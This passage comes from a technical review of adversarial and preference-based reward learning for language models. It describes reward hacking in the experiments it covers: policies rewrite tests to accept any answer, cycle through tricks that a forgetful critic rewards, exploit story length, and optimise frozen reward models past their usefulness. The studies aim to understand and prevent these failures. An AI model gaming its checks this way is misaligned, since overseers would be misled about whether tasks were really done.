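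RARO's advantage over fine-tuning on Countdown comes from reasoning. The fine-tuned model had learned to give an answer immediately, so a larger token limit didn't help it. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than the fine-tuned model. With 4,096 tokens, twice the limit used in training, it solved 61.3%. The RARO policy learned to try expressions until it found one that worked. In one published example, it found the answer on the twentieth attempt, after calling results of 36, 41 and 50 "too low" for a target of 24. The critic doesn't receive the reasoning, so it can't penalise such mistakes.

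RARO was further behind the verifiable reward on DeepMath. One would expect this if a discriminator works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, but deciding which of two answers to a DeepMath problem is right often requires solving it.

The DeepMath demonstrations contained only the correct final answers. A program can compute a verifiable reward from the same data by comparing each of the policy's answers with the correct one. DeepMath therefore tests how well a critic can replace an existing check, and gives only indirect evidence about tasks that have no such check.

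The critic can also help after training. Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, slightly above the 66.2% that the model trained with a verifiable reward reached in one attempt. The critic could therefore still usefully rank answers at the end of the game, which an ideal discriminator could not do.

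On Countdown, RARO's training steps took 15% longer than steps of ordinary training with a verifiable reward, and on DeepMath they took 32% longer. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown, because the critic has to learn to distinguish the answers before its rewards are useful.

### How the policy fooled a forgetful critic

Cai and colleagues removed one component of RARO at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

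| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

They conclude that every component is essential, but each score has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the results provide little evidence about whether ties or a shared model help. The evidence is stronger for the store of past answers and the critic's reasoning.

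Without the store of past answers, the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that the critic wrongly rewarded. Each time the critic learned to reject one trick, it forgot how to reject another, and the policy switched to that one. After about 300 steps the critic's reward was swinging widely, and eventually it output a tie every time, so the policy stopped learning. Reward hacking therefore occurred even though the critic was learning throughout. Updating the critic removes an exploit only until the critic forgets it, so the store keeps every past answer.

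The critic that gave verdicts without reasoning also ended up labelling every comparison a tie. Even in the full method, about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 steps. The final policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so the critic was probably labelling many comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one as ties.

### Poems

Poetry is closer to the kind of task RARO is meant for. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each, so that the original poem could serve as the expert's answer. GPT-5 then judged the policy's poems against the originals on 256 held-out prompts:

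| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.3% wins | 7.8% wins |
| 3B | 2.3% wins | 17.2% wins |
| 7B | 5.9% wins | 25.0% wins |

RARO does much better than fine-tuning but still falls short of the poets, since a policy that matched them would win about half the time. The critic's rewards seem to agree less well with the judge on poetry than on DeepMath. When the critic chose the best of 16 poems by the 7B model, the win rate stayed at 25.0%.

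Training was less stable on poems than on mathematics. The rewards of the policy and the critic fluctuated, and so did the policy's validation score, although it trended upwards. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this was harmful instability and how much was movement between equally good styles. The critic's reward for a tie, which was only 0.5 on this task, may have contributed. The critic can earn that much by guessing, so training did little to encourage ties, which are supposed to keep the reward steady. Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

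When scores go up and down like this, the result depends on when training stops. For every method, Cai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. For poems, computing that score requires a judge such as GPT-5, even though training doesn't use one.

### Rewarding correct answers that look human

For some tasks, an automated check covers only part of what people want. A program can test whether a bug fix works, but it can't easily test whether a programmer would want to read the fix. Damani and colleagues' method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), uses a discriminator for the part that the check misses. The policy's reward is the verifiable reward multiplied by D, the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer.

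The discriminator affects the reward only when an answer is correct, so the policy answers it trains on are all correct. Half of these are recent and half are sampled at random from all earlier ones. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, Damani and colleagues pause its training whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly.

The bug-fixing test used 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix. VARL raised a 7B model's success rate from 50% to 65%, about the same rate as training on the verifiable reward alone achieved. The VARL-trained model's changes were about as small as the human ones, while the model trained on the verifiable reward alone mostly rewrote the programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

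One of the faulty programs used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the output of a sorting command that returns nothing. The fine-tuned model corrected only the first error. VARL corrected both and changed almost nothing else. The policy trained only on the verifiable reward wrote a new program, which in this case was wrong.

Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator's reward alone. It learned to make small changes but fixed no more bugs than before. RARO, by contrast, improved correctness without a verifiable reward. This may be because RARO's critic reasons before giving a verdict, while VARL's discriminator outputs a probability immediately. Correctness is often harder to recognise without reasoning than the size of a change. RARO's own results without critic reasoning fit this explanation, though nobody has compared the two kinds of critic on the same task.

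### A check that the policy could cheat

VARL's most direct test of reward hacking uses a version of Countdown with a flawed check. The policy must return two files, one with its solution and one with the tests for it. It should leave the tests alone, but it can also pass by changing them to accept anything. The demonstrations came from the model o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way.

Ordinary training on the flawed check produced a 3B policy that almost always cheated. VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised the share of puzzles the policy really solved from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the policy was trained with a check it couldn't change.

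Cheating didn't stay low throughout VARL's training. It rose around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator came to recognise cheating as typical of the policy once it was common. A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose the discriminator looks only at whether an answer changes the tests, every demonstration passes and cheating always passes. The ideal D then gives these average rewards:

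| Share of the policy's passing answers that cheat | Reward for cheating | Honest attempt, right 20% of the time | Honest attempt, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

At first the policy cheats less often than the demonstrations do, so the discriminator rewards cheating as evidence of a demonstration, and the policy learns to cheat more. As cheating becomes common, its reward falls. Honest attempts then start to receive a higher reward than cheating, especially once the policy gets better at solving the puzzles.

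This example doesn't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. If 10% of the policy's passing answers cheat, as in the demonstrations, an ideal D is 0.5 for both kinds of answer, and cheating still passes more reliably. The policy should therefore have ended up cheating at least 10% of the time. One likely reason it didn't is that the discriminator kept training on old cheating answers after the policy had stopped producing new ones. By then the policy produced too few cheating answers to learn that the reward for them had gone up again. If this is right, VARL cheated less than its demonstrations partly because it didn't match them exactly.

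The exploit was also easy to detect because the discriminator's input included the changed tests. An exploit would not lower D if the answer still looked like a demonstration. Damani and colleagues say their results don't mean VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

### Why a KL penalty did not stop the cheating

A common way to keep a policy close to human answers is to fine-tune it on them and then add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues tried this on the flawed check with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The policy cheated in more than 96% of its answers at every weight.

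They point out that a KL penalty compares token probabilities, and that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A rough calculation shows how weak the penalty was. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats 10% of the time, as its demonstrations do. A policy that always cheats, but otherwise writes like that model, has a KL divergence from it of log 10, or about 2.3. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while raising the pass rate from 20% to 100% gains 0.8. The weight would have to be about 0.35 to cancel that gain. The experiment therefore shows only that KL penalties of ordinary strength fail here. A much stronger penalty might prevent the cheating, but it would also make it harder for the policy to learn to solve the puzzles.

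VARL multiplies the two rewards instead of adding them, which also matters. Suppose D is 0.1 for a cheating answer and 0.6 for an honest attempt that is right 20% of the time. If the trainer multiplies the rewards, cheating earns 0.10 and an honest attempt earns 0.12 on average. If the trainer adds them, cheating earns 1.1 and an honest attempt 0.8, so the policy should learn to cheat despite the low D. In the experiments, this choice made a large difference on the flawed check but very little on bug fixing, where a small change to the program tends to raise D whether or not it fixes the bug.

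### Stories and the length shortcut

Damani and colleagues also trained an 8B model to write stories, using 25,000 popular human answers to writing prompts on Reddit. Because a story's quality can't be verified directly, they replaced the verifiable reward with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgment of whether the policy's story was better than the human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a stronger model, GPT-5.5.

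Training on Gemini's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but a much narrower range of stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the stories people wrote. About 30% were overwritten, while people and the other methods almost never produced overwritten stories. VARL's stories were more varied, and their mix was closer to that of the human stories.

The discriminator in this test received Gemini's summaries of the stories instead of the full text. Each summary covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, with at most three sentences on each. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down, and Gemini's verdicts got worse.

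Length is one of the easiest differences for a discriminator to learn. If human stories are longer, it rewards long stories, and the policy can quickly lengthen its own. Once they are too long, the discriminator rewards short ones, and the policy overshoots again. Żołna and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot arm, where the irrelevant cue was the blocks' starting positions. The arm couldn't change those, so it stopped getting rewards. A language model can change the length of its stories, so the length keeps shifting as the discriminator changes.

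The summaries remove most of the information about length, but they add Gemini's judgements of quality, because the instructions for writing them include assessing whether the story is engaging and whether it is original or clichéd. Gemini therefore influenced both parts of the reward, and a story that it overrated could have gained from both.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A reward for the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic that can score every token of the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, is named after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but its critic is an ordinary classifier without the policy's probability built in. The reward is the classifier's log-odds.

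R-AIRL also changes the labels, counting the policy's reasoning as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert and as a negative example otherwise. Copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors also count as negatives. This is similar to AGILE's attempt to remove successes from the negatives, but in R-AIRL the trainer can identify successes by comparing answers.

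The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: school mathematics, medicine and a mix of academic subjects. With a score for only the last token, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. It gained 14 to 16 points on school mathematics. In the other six combinations, the differences ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7, and most were too small to be conclusive. The comparison omits the models' scores before training, so some of the large gains may be due to fine-tuning making the models worse.

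Having the critic score every token gives more detailed feedback but made training less stable. One model's accuracy on school mathematics was 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token and 38.4% when it scored every token. The critic makes some mistakes, and scoring more tokens gives those mistakes more chances to affect the policy. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy didn't.

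R-AIRL is meant for tasks without a verifiable reward, but comparing final answers provides much of the same information. These comparisons raised a 3B model's score on school mathematics from 31% to 56%. Training with a true verifiable reward still did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations, by 1 to 5 points when the critic scored only the last token.

Picking the answer that the trained critic scored highest out of 16 was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. Fanconi and colleagues also inserted single errors into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. With the best critic, the drop was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, against about 56% by chance. The inserted errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, much like those in the critic's training data, so natural mistakes may be harder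 to find.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2026) also scores parts of the reasoning, but adds these scores to a verifiable reward. It divides the reasoning into complete steps of similar length, and a second language model, the discriminator, judges whether each step is sound and briefly explains why. The discriminator is rewarded for detecting errors or for telling different sources of reasoning apart. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised a 7B model's score from 54.0 to 61.3 and an 8B model's from 43.7 to 53.7. These gains amount to about two and three problems out of 30, respectively.

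### A critic that has to find a specific mistake

An adversarial critic doesn't have to compare the policy to a demonstrator. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one likely mistake in the policy's answer, such as a false date in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. An external validator checks whether the mistake is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The reward depends on the validator's check, so the policy can't earn it just by making its answers resemble an expert's.

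After RLAC training, 88.9% of the facts in an 8B model's eight-sentence biographies were correct. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and required 5.7 times as many checks. A policy trained on a frozen reward model reached 72.3%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a 4B model became slightly less accurate than before training.

They also compared a frozen critic with an updated one on biographies by the 4B model:

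| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Updated | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Wu and colleagues say that the frozen critic's results look better than they are because the policy learned to state fewer facts. This criticism is reasonable, but the updated critic's policy also made more mistakes, and a slightly smaller share of its facts were correct. Which critic is better depends on whether readers want more information or fewer errors.

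Their coding experiment gives clearer evidence for updating the critic. Over training, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% with an updated one. The frozen critic kept proposing small variations on old tests, and the policy learned to avoid those. Updating the critic had only a small effect on the policy itself. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the updated critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

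### Small models and AI judges

All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and RARO's results don't show clearly how it would perform with larger ones. On DeepMath, RARO scored 9.6 points below the verifiable reward at 1.5B, 6.7 points below at 3B and 8.7 points below at 7B. Each gap has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, so there is no evidence that the gap shrinks with size. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% at 1.5B to 49.7% at 3B. Accuracy with the verifiable reward also fell, from 57.7% to 53.5%, so the adversarial game probably didn't cause the drop. Only the poems improved steadily with size relative to the human originals.

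A larger model could make adversarial training more or less stable. RARO uses the same model as policy and critic, so a better policy comes with a better critic, but the better policy may also find exploits that are harder to recognise. Cai and colleagues leave larger models and longer reasoning to future work.

The evidence on writing also depends on AI judges. The poetry and story results include no ratings from human readers, although the GAD experiments included some. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) also uses AI judges, both to train a critic that suggests revisions and to measure the results. Relying on AI judges is a problem because, in the story experiment, GPT-5.5 gave the highest win rate of any trained policy to the one whose stories were least like human writing.

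## Comparisons with preference-based reward learning

Preference-based reward learning uses people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, so it can work when people recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person would have found it very hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints.

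### How a preference model learns

In that work, a person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or skips the pair if comparing them is impossible. The preference model gives every step a reward and adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the person prefers clip A:

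P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training minimises −log P for the choices people made. With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips, and each answer gets a single score.

Suppose the model scores one poem 1.2 and another 0.4. It then predicts a 69% chance that a reader prefers the first. If the reader does prefer it, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the reader prefers the second, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the other direction more than twice as hard. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits how much one careless answer can change the model.

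GAD's discriminator uses the same loss as a preference model, but the teacher's answer is always marked as the better one, which changes what the reward means. Suppose the poet being imitated rhymes 80% of the time, but readers prefer a rhymed poem to an unrhymed one in 95% of comparisons. A preference model learns to score rhymed poems higher by log 19, or about 2.94, however often the policy rhymes. A discriminator stops rewarding rhyme once the policy also rhymes 80% of the time. The preference model has the better target if readers are better off with more rhyme, but readers who prefer rhyme in single comparisons might still be bored by a whole book of rhymed poems.

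| | Adversarial reward modelling | Preference-based reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Demonstrations, plus the policy's own outputs | Judgements of pairs of outputs |
| What the reward means | How much likelier an output is under the demonstrations than under the policy | How strongly a judge would prefer one output to another |
| When the reward changes | Throughout training, with no new labels | Only when someone supplies new judgements |
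| What limits performance | The quality of the demonstrations and what the discriminator can detect | What the judges can recognise and which outputs they have compared |
| Typical failures | Unstable training, forgotten exploits, rewards for irrelevant cues | Exploits in unfamiliar outputs, excessive length, judges' own mistakes |

### Freezing the preference model

Christiano and colleagues normally collected judgements throughout training. In one test they collected them all at the beginning instead, using a program that labelled clips according to the true reward. The policies did badly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The early clips mostly showed an untrained policy, so the preference model had little chance to learn what good play looked like. The test was therefore easy to fail, as was the test of a frozen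 discriminator in the GAD experiment.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested frozen reward models under much more favourable conditions. They trained policies on nine games, starting from human demonstrations and collecting up to 6,800 judgements during training. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run, which had already been used to train a successful policy, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than the policies trained with a changing reward. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

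When Ibarz and colleagues kept updating the reward model with new judgements, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They compare updating the reward model this way to adversarial training, because the policy finds an exploit and new labels then teach the reward model to reject it.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a preference model for text stays accurate as the policy changes. One of their tasks was to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a 50-word passage, so a program could compute the true reward. They trained a preference model once on 50,000 comparisons and tracked how often it agreed with the true reward about the policy's latest outputs. Agreement generally fell during training, and at some points it was close to 50%, which is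 no better than guessing. Preference models trained on a few thousand labels, most of them added during policy training, stayed well above chance and sometimes improved. On more realistic chat prompts, updating the preference model helped less.

### How far a policy can optimise a frozen reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a frozen preference model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check much smaller preference models. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

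They describe the results with a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. With reinforcement learning, the true score follows

R = d(α − β log d)

With best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the preference model picks one, it follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how much optimisation raises the true score, and β describes how quickly the preference model's errors cancel that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

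Both curves rise and then fall. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the curve returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. A trainer who can see only the preference model's score cannot tell that the peak has passed, because that score continues to rise.

Larger preference models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the true score fell. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence that larger policies don't peak sooner, since two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

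Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the initial policy. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their settings, but it is consistent with the VARL experiment, in which ordinary KL penalties didn't prevent cheating.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't help, and may have made over-optimisation worse. So although SODA's fixed pairs of answers may limit how actively a student can search for exploits, they don't guarantee that more training is better.

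### Retraining with fresh judgements

The formula also gives a prediction for repeated retraining. Suppose the trainer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new preference model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The table uses illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True score, one frozen model | True score, four rounds |
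|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.98 | 4.44 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 | 5.12 |
| 10.0 | 100 | −1.51 | 5.42 |

At a distance of 7.4, one frozen model leaves the policy no better than at the start, while four rounds give it nearly its best score. The second round adds 2.56, the third 1.50 and the fourth 1.06, so each extra round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, so it can't describe a discriminator that changes at every step. They also point out that retraining doesn't reduce the part of the error captured by α, such as random noise in the preference model's scores.

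*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7B reward model again judged the answers in place of a human. A new preference model was trained on these judgements, and the policy was then trained on that model's scores. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round. For most versions the gains shrank after the third round, roughly in line with the formula, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the preference models 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds could differ for current systems.

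Results depended heavily on how retraining was done. The best came from training each new preference model on all the judgements so far, much as RARO's critic trains on a store of all past answers. Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the previous round's policy often failed, because later rounds couldn't undo bad behaviour learned in earlier ones. An adversarial trainer always continues from the previous policy, but it corrects the reward much more often, which should give the policy less time to learn bad behaviour. Frequent updates aren't always enough, though, as RARO's cycling tricks show.

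Fresh preference labels and discriminator updates both train the reward model on behaviour that the policy has only recently started to produce. The experiments on freezing the reward are evidence for updating it, but not evidence that demonstrations are a better source of updates than preferences.

Preference-based and adversarial reward learning differ in cost and in what the labels contain. People took three to five seconds per judgement when comparing short game clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one run. Long answers take longer to judge, and an expert's time is more expensive. AI judges also cost money. Singhal and colleagues paid $60 per run for 500 GPT-4 judgements, and reduced the number they needed by having the updated preference model judge tens of thousands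 of further pairs.

A discriminator can be trained without human judgments because each example is labelled by its source, but this means every policy output gets the same label, however good it is. Suppose a policy trained to imitate a poet writes a poem better than any of the poet's. A reader can say it is better, and a preference model trained on that judgment will reward similar poems. In the discriminator's training data, the poem is labelled only as the policy's work.

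### Direct comparisons on language models

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared a reward learned from demonstrations with a preference model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, and the trained models were much weaker: GPT-2 for a harmlessness task and a 2B Gemma model for a helpfulness task.

They argue that comparing GPT-4's answers directly with a weaker model's answers can encourage reward hacking. The discriminator can recognise GPT-4 by its choice of verbs or its formatting and ignore whether an answer is helpful. This gets worse as the weaker model improves, because the differences in quality shrink while the differences in style remain. Żołna and colleagues had the same problem with their robot arm.

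Sun and van der Schaar fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train a discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so the differences between them should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. Separate reward models scored the answers selected by this discriminator higher than those selected by discriminators trained on the demonstrations themselves.

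A discriminator trained to tell a model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterwards rewards whatever fine-tuning changed, including changes for the worse. For example, fine-tuning on chat data made one of Cui and colleagues' models worse at mathematics, so a discriminator trained on that model's before and after answers might well learn to score wrong answers above correct ones.

For the main comparison, the fine-tuned model wrote many answers to each prompt, and each reward picked one. GPT-4 then judged the two choices:

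| Task | Demonstration reward wins | Tie | Preference model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The reward learned from demonstrations was clearly better than the preference-based reward on harmlessness and probably slightly worse on helpfulness, though Sun and van der Schaar describe the two as matching. The two rewards came from unequal data. The demonstration reward learned indirectly from about 26,000 GPT-4 answers for harmlessness and 43,000 for helpfulness, while the preference-based reward learned from people's judgements of pairs of answers in an older public dataset. GPT-4 also acted as the judge, which may have favoured the reward derived from its own answers. The discriminator was never updated and no policy was trained on it, so the experiment compares two sources of data for a frozen reward and doesn't test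 adversarial training.

A newer study avoids the mismatch in data. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, took three sets of preference pairs and trained one reward on the preferred answers alone, as if they were demonstrations. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning with no adversary. They then checked how often each reward scored the preferred answer in a new pair higher:

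| Data and model | Preferred answers only | Bradley–Terry, both answers | Their method, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Harmlessness, BART | 70.4% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.8% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness, BART | 69.2% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 62.1% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Summaries, BART | 59.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Surprisingly, training on the preferred answers alone matched a standard preference model. The paper's own method usually did better with both answers, so the rejected ones do seem to contain useful information. However, five of the six results for preferred answers only are identical, to two decimal places, to those of a version that still used the rejected answers in one part of its training, so one set of results may be a mistake. Even if the results are right, people had to compare answers to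 find the preferred ones, so this experiment doesn't remove the need for human judgements.

None of these experiments compares an updated discriminator with a preference model that also receives fresh judgements. That comparison would be the fairest test, ideally with equal human time spent on demonstrations and judgements.

### Using demonstrations and preferences together

Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. In some runs, they also paired demonstration clips with clips from this early policy and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. A discriminator uses labels of this kind, but the reward model also learned from real comparisons throughout training. The automatic labels improved results on the three games where exploration is hardest. After adjusting for each game's range of scores, the worst game's result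 with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 judgements was better than the median game's result with 6,800 judgements alone.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, brought the same combination to language models and kept updating the adversarial part. Their reward model minimises

loss on (GPT-4's answer, policy's answer) + 10 × loss on (preferred answer, rejected answer)

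Both terms in the reward model's objective use the Bradley–Terry loss. The first works like GAD's discriminator, and the second keeps the reward close to people's judgements, so the reward model can't succeed just by recognising GPT-4's style. After each update, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score.

The policy was a 7B model called Alpaca. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model trained on more preference data:

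| Round | Frozen preference model | Adversarial, restarted each round | Adversarial, updated continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 1.95 |

In the restarted version, each round's reward model began from the original preference model. Continuous updating was slightly better in the second round but worse than the frozen model in the third, even though human judgements made up most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the continuously updated model's predicted probabilities had become much less reliable.

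The gain over the frozen model is also hard to interpret. Both methods used the same human judgements, but only the adversarial one had GPT-4's answers to about 20,000 prompts. A fairer baseline would have used those answers too, for example through supervised fine-tuning. Policies trained with the frozen model were still improving in the third round, so the experiment was probably too short to test whether adversarial updates prevent over-optimisation.

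An alternative is to train the discriminator on many policies before using it on any particular one. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model, POLAR, to recognise whether outputs come from the same policy. Its reward measures how close the policy being trained is to a target policy with the desired behaviour. POLAR can learn differences that recur across many policies, while an ordinary discriminator learns only what distinguishes the demonstrations from one policy's outputs.

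The 7B version of POLAR agreed with preference judgements 85.5% of the time on creative writing and 81.0% on science and mathematics, compared with 57.9% and 54.8% for the best earlier reward models. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised the average score of a 32B Qwen model on 20 benchmarks from 64.5% to 70.5%. That policy is more than twice the size of the largest GAD student. Pre-training gives POLAR far more training data than a reward model trained only on judgements, so the comparison reflects the extra data as well as the method. The results also do not show how long a policy could train on the reward before finding exploits.

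Juneja, Nathani and Wang's *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, against a separate generator whose only purpose is to fool it. The generator takes a correct step and tries to change it into a wrong one that the reward model accepts. It gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of its training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past generators so that it continues to catch old errors.

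Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide other models through mathematics problems, and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model. A plain average of the five tests gives a smaller gain, between 1.8 and 2.9 points for the four models in their main comparison. A generator has the advantage of finding the reward model's errors before a policy exploits them, but it needs a way to tell whether a changed step is wrong. They used a program that compares the step with a reference solution, and most creative tasks have no equivalent. They also didn't train a policy on the reward in these tests, so it is unclear how much the extra robustness would reduce reward hacking.

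### Should the policy aim to match the demonstrations?

A discriminator penalises anything the policy does much more often than the demonstrator, which helps when a reward is right about ordinary behaviour but wrong about extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a preference model that learns that longer answers are better, which may be true in its training data but not for answers ten times as long. A discriminator can penalise very long answers without being given an ideal length, because they are absent from the demonstrations. Similarly, it would penalise endless volleys in Pong if the demonstrations were recordings of people who finish their points.

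The same mechanism copies the demonstrator's flaws. In the game Breakout, a good strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The person who recorded the demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues didn't do this, and labels that automatically favoured the demonstrations made the policy worse. A trainer can remove weak demonstrations, which requires some judgement of quality but much less than comparing outputs throughout training. A separate reward for success can also help if it penalises those flaws.

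Human judges also have flaws. When Ibarz and colleagues used people instead of a program to label clips, the policies did clearly worse on three of the nine games. These people had tried to encourage promising moves, and some policies got stuck repeating those moves without achieving anything. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance because they showed the whole route to a reward.

Matching the demonstrator is also a poor target for a less capable policy. Suppose a person carries a tall stack of plates to the kitchen in one trip, but a clumsy robot drops the stack whenever it tries. The robot should make two trips. But the demonstrations include neither two trips nor broken plates, so an ideal discriminator outputs zero for both. A person comparing the two results would easily choose the unbroken plates. In practice, a discriminator might generalise well enough to score the unbroken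 plates higher. The trainer could also add a demonstration of two trips, but only after noticing the problem.

The discriminator does not detect some differences, such as false statements in a fluent answer or a banana dropped out of the camera's view. Preference-based learning has the same problem. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A discriminator could do better here if it received measurements that a person can't easily interpret, such as the forces on each finger. But nothing in its training makes it give more weight to the differences that matter, unless the trainer chooses its inputs carefully.

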